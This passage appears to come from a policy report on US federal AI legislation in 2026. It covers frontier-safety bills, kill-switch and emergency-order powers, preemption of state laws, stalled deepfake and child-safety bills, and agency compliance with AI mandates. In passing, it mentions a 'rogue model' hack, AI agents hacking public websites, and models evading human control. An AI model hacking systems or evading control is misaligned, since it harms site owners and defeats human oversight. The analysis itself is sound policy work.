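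The test of adequacy is also debatable. It treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A very useful model could therefore pass even with a substantial chance of causing a disaster. Verifiers would have to compare two quantities that nobody can measure well, and the risk may fall on people who don't receive the benefits.

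Private verifiers are a political compromise that gives Democrats someone outside the company with access to its records, without the corps of federal inspectors that Republicans want to avoid. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the June draft called for audits twice a year, so the annual audit in the July bill looks like a concession to the companies.

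### Emergency orders and kill switches

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and expire after 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to allow it. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation would be a crime.

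A company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive every order. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk by any other means, so a company worried about improvised orders from the White House might prefer this to having no law.

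The power has two weak points. It covers only a present or impending danger, so a model with serious but less immediate risks could stay in use. The Secretary also does not have to act, even after a verifier's warning.

Other members have proposed "kill switch" legislation. Solender reported that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was promoting a bill with Nathaniel Moran to make AI companies build a human-activated switch into their systems. In July, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a House bill that would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models. An effective shutdown would need both the switch and the authority to order its use. Neither would help much once someone had copied the weights, because they could run the copy without the switch.

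These powers are harder to agree on than audits because a shutdown could take a company's main product off the market overnight. They are still easier to agree on than compulsory federal testing, because most companies would expect never to receive an emergency order, whereas testing would affect every major release. The six House sponsors, who needed terms that both parties could accept, included emergency orders in their bill but no federal test before release.

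### Federal testing before release

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who lead the GUARD Act, also wrote the main Senate bill on testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), dated 29 September 2025, would create an evaluation program in the Department of Energy. Developers of models above a computing threshold would have to submit them before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. As described there, the bill would require companies to take part but would not necessarily require their models to pass.

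According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the department would have 90 days to set up the program and would offer standardized and classified tests of how likely a system is to cause an incident. Classified testing matters because some of the most worrying abilities, such as help with nuclear weapons, are hard to test without secret information. The bill defines an incident broadly, including significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. This breadth may attract members who care more about jobs than about weapons, but evaluators would also have to cover subjects that nobody can test in a laboratory.

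The program would last up to seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for a permanent framework, and then update it at least once a year. Like the June bills, S. 2938 would have officials study the problem before Congress settled on lasting rules, but it would require companies to cooperate during the study.

The two Hawley-Blumenthal bills are a good guide to where agreement ends. The Judiciary Committee approved their bill on chatbots and minors 22 to 0. In September 2026, nearly a year after introducing their bill on testing, the two senators were still writing to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on it. In their letter, they argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" and cited recent cases in which AI agents had hacked public websites.

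Compulsory testing comes last in this order mainly because the executive branch has already chosen voluntary testing. A few days before the Great American AI Act draft came out, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. Testing at the NIST center is also voluntary, and every member who voted on the CAISI bill agreed to keep it that way. A member who supports testing in general can point to these programs without supporting S. 2938.

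### The override of state laws as the price

The sponsors offered preemption to the companies, and to the Republicans who sympathize with them, in return for accepting these duties. Peters presented the FRONTIER Act as setting clear national standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". A company would have one set of rules and one main regulator. Supporters of regulation would gain duties that apply nationwide and an emergency power that no state can match.

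The sponsors changed the terms between June and July.

| | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws it would override | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model | Duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and verification, and incident reporting |
| How long | Three years | No end date in the sponsors' summary |
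| State attorneys general | Could enforce the federal standards | Could enforce them after opting in |
| State laws on how people use AI | Kept | Kept |

The draft would have overridden more state law. According to a document from Trahan's office quoted by Roll Call, that included California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which covers marking AI-generated content. The document described the three frontier safety laws as "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. Laws on companion chatbots would have survived, according to DLA Piper. The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause would probably spare the training-data and marking laws, since neither is about catastrophic risk, but its sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets.

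So the July version takes fewer powers from the states but may take them permanently. Under the three-year limit, the override would have lapsed unless Congress renewed it. Without a limit, states could regain their powers only if Congress voted to return them, and 41 of the 100 senators could block that.

Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their first federal frameworks. If the override of state law took effect at once, developers' state duties could end before their federal ones began.

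House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found opposition among groups representing industry, civil society and labor, though it called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates for AI regulation, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the draft turned the existing minimum for state laws into a maximum. He argued that states had acted for two decades when Congress stalled and would no longer be able to.

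The Under Secretary could update the federal standard's minimum requirements every year. But Carson's point still holds for any danger the federal duties do not cover, and the people making the updates would answer to a Commerce Secretary who might not want strong requirements.

Other safety advocates liked the draft's duties on developers but objected to its limits on state law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said it did not justify preempting the states. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but concluded that Congress should not pass it as written. The institute wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The July bill moved towards narrower preemption.

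The White House and the sponsors agree on most of the powers states should lose. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House thinks states should not regulate AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but should keep general laws on fraud and on protecting consumers and children. It disagrees with the sponsors about what the law should require of companies in return, because it wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

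The bargain is hard to close because safety groups want the duties without the override, and the White House wants the override with few duties. Each also prefers the present situation, in which three states regulate and federal reviews are voluntary, to a deal it thinks too generous to the other side. The Science Committee's June bills avoided this problem because nobody had to give up an existing law to get them. An override with nothing attached failed when negotiators dropped it from the defense bill in late 2025.

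### Why public support has not produced a vote

Voters of both parties seem to want more than Congress has passed. In July 2026, *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong bipartisan support for a federal agency to regulate AI and for a government-designed test to hold developers accountable. Both are among the measures least likely to pass. The House sponsors avoided a new agency by putting their regulator inside the Commerce Department, and compulsory federal testing has made the least progress of any measure.

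A poll like this measures whether people like an idea, not whether they would change their vote over it. It also leaves out the trade that divides Congress. Someone who favors a federal test might oppose it if it meant losing a state law. Members can therefore ignore the result with little political risk, or respond with a voluntary program that sounds similar.

Public alarm rose sharply in September after warnings from AI company employees, and it led to more activity in Congress. Solender described several new bipartisan efforts within a week, including a House caucus for AI small businesses that planned to work on a federal framework. A group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until the House passed safeguards. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* quotes them granting that "Reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI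 and insisting only that Congress had to act. They agreed on the urgency, but Congress would still have to agree on the text of a bill.

Johnson controls what reaches the House floor, and he had signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess lasting until after the election. He said Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump went further, calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. By the end of the month, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on consumers' electricity costs.

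Crises sometimes break this kind of deadlock. Solender points to the Congress of 2021 and 2022, which passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Those laws had support from the president and the leaders of both chambers, but in September 2026 the pressure for AI legislation came from rank-and-file members. Most bills would also still have needed 60 votes in the Senate.

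Lieu has privately urged Democratic leaders to set up a bipartisan select committee on AI if they retook the House. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) sees an appetite for heavy regulation among the new members but notes that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto, which he expects to favor light rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, the same share that suspension of the rules requires in the House. A bill on developers' duties that the president opposed would therefore need support as broad as a bill naming a post office gets, while keeping the provisions that sponsors usually remove to win that support.

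## Why bills without opponents still fail

Support that broad does not guarantee enactment either. In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills by voice vote. At least six of them never became law, and sponsors brought new versions to the same committee in June 2026. A committee vote shows only what a few dozen members will accept. Afterwards, House leaders must agree to schedule the bill, no senator can object, and both chambers must pass the same text before the Congress ends.

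### One senator's objection

On 12 June 2024, Dick Durbin asked the Senate to pass the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent. The bill would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make or spread them. It had not had a committee vote, so Durbin also asked to remove it from the Judiciary Committee. His cosponsors included conservative Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Mike Lee. According to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024), Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming objected, and the request failed.

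Lummis said she strongly supported the bill's intent but thought its definitions were too broad. She feared that platforms unknowingly hosting forgeries would face a flood of lawsuits. She pointed to a rival bill from Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, which later became the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Daily Dot reported that she announced her support for the rival bill six days after objecting.

Durbin replied that the bill put no liability on technology platforms and covered only people who knew, or recklessly disregarded, that the victim had not consented. The text the Senate later passed mostly supports him. It allows suits against "any person" who knowingly discloses a forgery, so a platform that unknowingly hosts one faces little risk of liability. The answer might be less clear for a platform that ignored a victim's complaint. But the bill Lummis preferred put the heavier burden on platforms, through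 its 48-hour removal duty.

The next day Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, complained on the floor that "only one member" had blocked the bill, according to Axios. On 23 July he made the request himself, and nobody objected. Two days later he said that the bill had passed late in the evening, after most senators had left.

Lummis did not speak when the bill passed, so her reasons for letting it through are unclear. The text may have changed a little. In June, Durbin described the bill as covering people who "possess" forgeries, while the amendment printed in the Congressional Record in July covered only those who possess them and intend to disclose them. He may have been summarizing the same wording, because both requests used a substitute under his and Chuck Grassley's names. Schumer's criticism may also have mattered. A senator who places a hold privately risks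 little, but Durbin had made Lummis object in public, after a speech about schoolgirls whose classmates had faked nude pictures of them.

The objection delayed the bill by six weeks. It did no lasting damage in the Senate because it came in June, with half a year of the Congress left. The same objection in the last days of December would have ended the bill.

### A House majority that doesn't call the vote

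The House has delayed the DEFIANCE Act for much longer than Lummis did. The Senate's bill reached the House on 24 July 2024 and lapsed on 3 January 2025 (BillTrack50, *US S3696*). Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025, and the Senate again passed it unanimously on 13 January 2026, during an uproar over sexual images on Elon Musk's platform X (Bloomberg Government, *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images*, 2026). Durbin hoped that the TAKE IT DOWN Act had given the bill momentum (The Washington Times, 2026). By 2 December the House had still not voted, and the bill had waited there for about 16 months across the two Congresses.

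Hardly anyone opposes the bill in public. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, an online tracker of politicians' statements, lists eight serving members of Congress as supporters, none as opponents, and 525 with no stated position. Many senators have no stated position partly because the Senate twice passed the bill by unanimous consent, which doesn't record individual votes, so they never had to say that they favored it. Outside Congress, OpenAI is among those urging the House to pass it.

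The most widely circulated explanation for why the bill has stalled is that its House sponsor is Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat whom Republicans often campaign against. DeFrank (2026), in *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*, reported that she makes this claim herself, though she has an interest in doing so. *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill But They Don't Want to Pass It*, from the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, relayed similar accounts that unnamed people had given to Politico, including one who said of Republicans that "they don't want her to have this".

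A comparison with the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes the claim more plausible. That act dealt with the same abuse as the DEFIANCE Act and also regulated platforms, which the DEFIANCE Act does not, yet only two House members voted against it. But it had both White House support and a Republican lead sponsor in the Senate, and comparing two bills is not enough to separate the effects of the two kinds of support.

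Ocasio-Cortez blames the delay on Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee. Her version of the bill has sat there since May 2025, according to Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*. In July 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported the bill but was unsure of its status in committee.

The DEFIANCE Act can reach a House vote without going through Jordan's committee, because the House kept the Senate's version at the desk, where Speaker Johnson can bring it up directly. *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, a page from the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, therefore directs its campaign at Johnson and warns that the bill must start over if he does not act before the House breaks in December. Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a vote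 (CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026)).

### The ten AI bills of September 2024

Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, then the Republican chair of the Science Committee, told members that the nine bills at the main meeting did not impose regulations. Zoe Lofgren said the two parties had agreed on every bill and every amendment that members would offer, according to the transcript from Tech Policy Press.

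| Bill approved in September 2024 | Subject | What the committee did in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act | Computing power for researchers | Approved it again, 29–0 |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act | A federal center on AI safety and reliability | Approved a successor, the AI Security and Innovation Act, 29–0 |
| AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Reporting of AI incidents and flaws | Approved a successor on flaw reporting, 29–0 |
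| NSF AI Education Act | Scholarships and training | Approved it again, 33–0 |
| Workforce for AI Trust Act | Training for people who build and evaluate AI | Approved it again, 35–0 |
| LIFT AI Act | AI literacy in schools | Approved it again, 34–1 |
| AI Development Practices Act | A common way to describe AI systems | Approved a bill with a similar aim, the READ AI Models Act, 35–0 |
| Expanding AI Voices Act | Research at colleges that serve underrepresented groups | Defeated a similar proposal, offered as an amendment |
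| Small Business AI Advancement Act | Guidance for small firms | No similar bill among the ten |
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | Screening orders for synthetic DNA | No similar bill among the ten |

The last of these addressed the serious risk that a customer could order sequences that help to build a pathogen from companies that make DNA. The bill would have had NIST convene companies and experts to develop best practices and technical standards for screening such orders, but it would not have required anyone to screen. Two years later, the committee's AI package did not cover the subject, although the committee had raised no recorded objection to it.

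All ten bills were short of time because the committee approved them less than four months before the Congress ended, with a presidential election in between. House Republicans also had no settled position on AI that year. Axios reported in June 2024 that Steve Scalise, the majority leader, was meeting members of the House's AI task force and committee chairs to discuss one, and his spokesperson called the meeting a "first step". The majority leader's office runs the floor schedule, so it could easily put off bills on a subject the party was still debating.

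The two chambers had also not agreed on a common text. On 31 July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorized government work with companies on AI innovation and safety standards. Axios' *Tech policy bills to watch* (2024) noted that the bill had no House companion and might advance in a year-end package. Six weeks later the House committee approved a bill for a center on AI safety. Neither chamber had considered the other's bill, so negotiators would have had to merge the bills in a few weeks.

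The CREATE AI Act did not have that problem. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on the same day in July, so after the September meeting it was ready for a floor vote in both chambers, according to Axios. It still lapsed. By the time the House committee approved the bill again, the two years planned for the research resource's pilot had run out.

The delay may have mattered more for the testing center. The 2024 bill would have written a center for research on the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI into law before the new administration changed the existing center's mission in 2025. The administration would then have needed an act of Congress to drop those duties.

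### Two hours of floor time

A shortage of floor time, often blamed when small bills lapse, is a fair explanation in the Senate but a weak one in the House. Debate under suspension of the rules usually takes about 12 minutes per bill, so the House could have dealt with all ten of the Science Committee's June 2026 bills in about two hours.

Saxena counted 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer. By 17 September, none of them had reached the floor. The campaign recess then pushed any vote into the few weeks between the election and the new year.

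Leaders did find time that week for a bill about AI's effect on electricity prices, which the House passed on 16 September. St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. According to an Associated Press summary, the electricity bill would require state utility regulators to consider a standard under which data centers pay the full cost of the new power they need, but the summary does not mention any duty to adopt it. The bill was about as binding as the ones still waiting, but it addressed a cost that voters see every month, and the election was seven weeks away.

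Few voters ask their representative about a documentation template, and a committee chair who wants a floor vote on a bill about one has to persuade the majority leader to choose it over other bills. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

Leaders may also have had a reason to wait. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft Great American AI Act tied its override of state laws to the codification of existing federal AI programs. If the House passes the codification separately, supporters of the override have less to offer Democrats in return. No leader has given this reason, so it is a guess, but it would apply to any uncontested bill that is also part of a larger, disputed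 one.

### Children's online safety and one disputed clause

The Kids Online Safety Act shows how a single clause can stop a bill with overwhelming support. On 25 July 2024 Schumer told the Senate that the bill had 68 cosponsors, more than the 60 votes needed to end debate. The Commerce Committee had approved it two years in a row. Parents whose children had killed themselves after experiences on social media had come to Washington to lobby for it. Schumer's speech appears in the Congressional Record under *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024) because senators were using that unrelated bill, which the House had already amended and sent back, to carry the children's legislation.

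According to Axios, the bill had only reached a subcommittee in the House at that time. For years, children's safety bills passed the Senate and then lapsed in the House without a vote. But on 29 June 2026, the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act by 267 to 117 (Stanciuc 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The package combines more than a dozen bills, including a version of the Kids Online Safety Act. It would require social media companies to give minors the strongest privacy and safety settings by default, bar children under 13 from private messaging, and require pornographic websites to verify ages.

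Almost 70% of the House members voting supported the package, more than suspension of the rules requires. It still faces a fight in the Senate because it leaves out the "duty of care", a general legal obligation on platforms to protect young users from harm. Senators call that clause essential.

Sympathetic victims helped the TAKE IT DOWN Act pass Congress, and the Kids Online Safety Act also addresses harms to such victims. But it would impose a general duty of care, which is open-ended, unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act's requirement to remove reported images. The same kind of duty divides members over the FRONTIER Act.

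The House package's mild chatbot rules for minors now depend on the outcome of this dispute over social media. The Senate can pass the House's text without the clause it wants, or add the clause and send the package back to the House, which has already rejected that clause. In the meantime, the chatbot rules have no effect. Attaching a small measure to a larger bill is risky when the larger bill is disputed.

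### What a unanimous committee vote predicts

The 29 to 0 vote for the testing center included under 7% of the House and no senators. Leaders can infer from it that a suspension vote would be safe, but it gives little indication of whether they will call one.

From 2019 to 2024, the Senate passed 29% of the House bills that first came up under suspension. If the House took up all ten of the June bills and the Senate passed them at the same rate, roughly three would become law under their own bill numbers. Each bill's real chance is lower than 29%, because many bills never get a House vote. If half of the ten got one, which looks generous given the summer of 2026, the chance for each would be about 15%.

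At least six of the ten bills from 2024 failed, and probably more, which fits a figure in that range. These bills are a fairer sample than the DEFIANCE Act or the Kids Online Safety Act, which are well known partly because they got stuck. But the sample is small, and it comes from one committee late in one Congress.

These figures leave out provisions that become law inside other bills, which is how most enacted AI measures have passed. A unanimous vote probably helps a provision get into such a bill, since negotiators on a defense bill want sections that won't lose them support. The 2024 votes best predicted the next committee vote. When the six clear successors came up in 2026, members cast one vote against them in total.

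If a bill can pass only by unanimous consent, the absence of a hold is better evidence that it will pass than the committee vote is, though senators can place a hold at any time. The DEFIANCE Act passed the Senate in 2024 without a committee vote.

### What lapses in January 2027

When the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unfinished bills lose their committee votes and any passage by one chamber. If the DEFIANCE Act lapses again, the Senate would have to pass it a third time, and any senator could object, as Lummis did. The House package on children's safety would need a new House vote. Sponsors would keep the agreed text and some knowledge of who objects to what.

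After the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections, a Democratic Speaker will control the House schedule. That Speaker would have no reason to deny Ocasio-Cortez a success, so the DEFIANCE Act's main obstacle in the House should disappear. But Democrats could then have a reason to deny Republican sponsors a success. The bill to codify the testing center had a Republican lead sponsor, and the new majority may prefer to pass a version under a Democrat's name. That would please Democratic members but give Republican senators less reason to let the bill pass without objection.

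Democrats will also be able to restore what they withdrew or lost in June, such as support for research at a wider range of colleges or a study of how data centers affect nearby communities. A House majority can pass such additions, but a small bill must still clear the Senate without any objection. Sponsors may therefore have to cut the new texts back to something close to the June versions or attach them to a must-pass bill.

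A new Congress gives sponsors more time. The Science Committee approved its AI bills in September of one election year and June of the next, leaving less than four months and then a little over six before the Congress ended. If it approved the same texts in spring 2027, sponsors would have more than a year and a half to get them through both chambers, and a six-week delay from an objection would matter much less.

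## Whether enacted AI measures are carried out

Even if Congress passes versions of the June bills in 2027, they will change little until agencies act on them. For a small law to build capacity, an agency has to meet the deadlines, find the money, hire people who understand AI and publish something others can use. Agencies have had similar AI mandates since 2019. Auditors have checked the results, and the early ones were poor.

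### The Stanford audit of early AI mandates

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), by three Stanford researchers, is the most detailed check on whether agencies carry out AI measures. It examines the AI in Government Act of 2020 and two executive orders from President Trump's first term, a 2019 order on AI research and regulation and a 2020 order on agencies' own use of AI. The act required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, to write guidance on buying and using AI. It also required the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, to create a job category for AI specialists.

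The researchers went through the three texts line by line and found 45 instructions of the "shall publish" or "shall review" kind. They recorded whether each had a deadline, had no deadline or was a continuing duty. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that each instruction had been carried out. Where a text was ambiguous, they interpreted it in the agency's favor.

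| Mandate | Done | Missed | Could not verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 on AI leadership (2019) | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| Executive Order 13960 on trustworthy AI (2020) | 13% | 13% | 75% |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| All 45 requirements | 27% | 16% | 58% |

(The paper's own table appears to have the headings for done and missed swapped, so the columns above follow its text. The text counts 11 requirements as done, but 27% of 45 is 12.)

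Agencies did worst on the mandate from Congress. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, set up the AI center that the act called for, but agencies met none of the four requirements that had a deadline. The personnel office had to send Congress a plan for the job category by May 2021, then create the category and estimate each agency's need for AI staff by July 2022. OMB had to issue its guidance by October 2021. Agencies then had until April 2022 to post plans consistent with that guidance, which they could not do because OMB had not written it.

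Six requirements are too few to show that statutes work less well than executive orders. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the act's deadlines all fell under a new president whose appointees had their own AI priorities, and agencies also carried out the 2020 order poorly. Even when agencies completed a requirement, they were often late. OMB issued its memorandum on how agencies should regulate AI about 16 months after the 2019 order's deadline.

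The researchers could not verify whether agencies had carried out a large share of these duties, and agencies may have done some of the work without publishing it. But many of the duties were meant to inform the public, and a report that nobody outside the agency can find does not do that.

### Missing plans and inventories

Lawrence and colleagues also checked two requirements agency by agency. One, from the 2019 order, was that agencies with regulatory powers publish a plan by May 2021 listing their legal authority over AI, the information they collected about it and any rules they were considering. Eighteen months after the deadline, 36 of the 41 agencies that were probably covered (88%) had not published a plan. These included the Department of Transportation, which regulates aircraft and car safety, and the Commerce Department, which contains NIST.

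The five published plans varied widely. The Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 statutes that let it regulate AI, more than 32 collections of AI-related information and four planned regulatory actions. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section. Both met the requirement, so counting published plans overstates how much planning took place.

The 2020 order required agencies to publish an inventory of their uses of AI. Of 220 agencies that might have been covered, 168 had no inventory of their own and did not appear in a parent department's. Many of the 220 are tiny, but 21 of the 37 largest parent agencies (57%) had published none either. Some of the published inventories were also doubtful. NIST and the National Science Foundation, which would carry out most of the June bills, each reported no uses of AI.

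Vague drafting caused some of this, because an agency can ignore a vague instruction without clearly violating it. The 2019 order did not name the agencies it covered, and when the researchers asked a member of the responsible White House committee for the list, they got no answer. The inventory rules did not specify whether an agency that used no AI had to report that.

Lawrence, Cui and Ho emphasize capacity most, though. In a summary of the work, they described a "leadership vacuum and capacity gap". Their paper cites an estimate that in 2020 about 60% of new machine learning PhDs went into industry and less than 2% into government.

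### Audits since 2023

Congress responded to the weak inventories by writing the inventory requirement into the defense authorization for fiscal 2023. Reporting then improved. A year after the Stanford count, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, found that NASA had submitted more than 300 uses of AI and the Commerce Department 285, according to Executive Gov, a news site on federal contracting. The same review, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that OMB still had not issued government-wide guidance on how agencies should acquire and use AI, which was by then more than two years late.

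OMB eventually issued a memorandum on agencies' use of AI. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), examines it together with President Biden's 2023 executive order. The order pushed the same agenda as the act of 2020, so the memorandum probably owed at least as much to the order as to the act. A president's staff can follow up with an agency every week, while a congressional committee usually learns of a missed deadline from a report.

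Funding remained scarce. BABL AI's *U.S. Federal AI Governance Sees Progress but Faces Key Challenges, Report Finds*, which appears to summarize the Stanford follow-up, reports that 35% of agencies explicitly addressed AI funding in their 2025 budget requests. The Defense Department asked for $435 million, but most other agencies sought modest sums averaging $270,000, enough to pay for one or two specialists.

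The list of duties has meanwhile grown, and in September 2025 GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in force. Officials at OMB and the White House science office, which hold many of the central duties, declined to meet with GAO's auditors, although the science office commented in writing. Congress relies on GAO to learn whether agencies follow its instructions, so Congress can do little about missed duties if the responsible officials won't talk to the auditors.

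No later audit seems to have repeated the line-by-line scoring of 2022, so it is hard to tell whether overall compliance has improved. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reported that agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. Lyskawa's *GAO Says Agencies Should Reflect On AI Procurements* (2026) noted that agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases, despite White House guidance to do so.

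### CAISI's money and staff

By comparison, the testing center at NIST has done a fair amount of work without a statute of its own. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under that year's executive order. President Trump repealed the order in 2025, but the institute survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its present mission and the name CAISI. FedScoop quotes him as saying that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but the center continued to evaluate models and remained industry's main contact in government.

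Its funding has never been enough for its assigned tasks. For fiscal 2025, the Biden administration requested an extra $47.7 million for AI research, testing and standards at NIST (NIST, 2024). Congress gave NIST's research account $857.2 million that year, about $118 million less than the administration requested for the account, which left little room for a new program.

The statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million of that to CAISI. The wording does not guarantee CAISI a minimum. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings the center to about $15 million a year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Britain's equivalent, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times that funding and more than three times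 the staff.

NIST's AI work, including CAISI, had 93 positions and $56 million in fiscal 2026. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST asks for 34 more positions and a total of $73 million. The $17 million increase equals the one planned for CAISI, from $11 million to $28 million, so most or all of the new positions are probably meant for CAISI. Funding for the rest of NIST's AI work would stay at $45 million.

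The center does not have this money yet. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft of the relevant spending bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year the bill would fund. Under the stopgap planned to last until March 2027, agencies would generally keep spending at about the previous year's rate and could not start new programs, so much of the hiring would have to wait.

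### CAISI's tests, and who sees the results

In May 2026 the center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the administration's directives. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models (Edwards 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). This is a respectable amount of work for an office with so little money, and companies gave it access voluntarily.

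The political problems began the same spring, when the White House removed the center's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Chris Fall replaced him. Later in May, the Commerce Department took the details of the three new agreements off its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) describes the arrangement, under which the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. CISA was poorly placed to take on more work. It had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

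A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. The Journal described this as a pause while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let the center publish where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and pointed to the center's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

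The pause was either partial or temporary, because the center's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. All the evaluations named in Budd's letter and on that page are of Chinese models. Those results may stay public because testing a rival's product offends no American company. The public has seen much less of what the center learned from the more than 40 evaluations it had completed by May.

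The center's official duties have shifted in the same direction. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed the center's focus areas as spreading the use of AI in the economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. By November the center had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch. The new name probably follows that order.

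NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center the lead only on "unclassified" evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That wording does not rule out work on models that evade human control, but it gives a cautious director little encouragement to start any.

Officials have also relied little on the center's tests. In 2026 the administration used export controls to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have done its own testing days beforehand, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on technical capabilities, but Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision. It also notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.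 These documents may leave out confidential results, so the comparison probably understates what CAISI found.

### What a statute would and would not add

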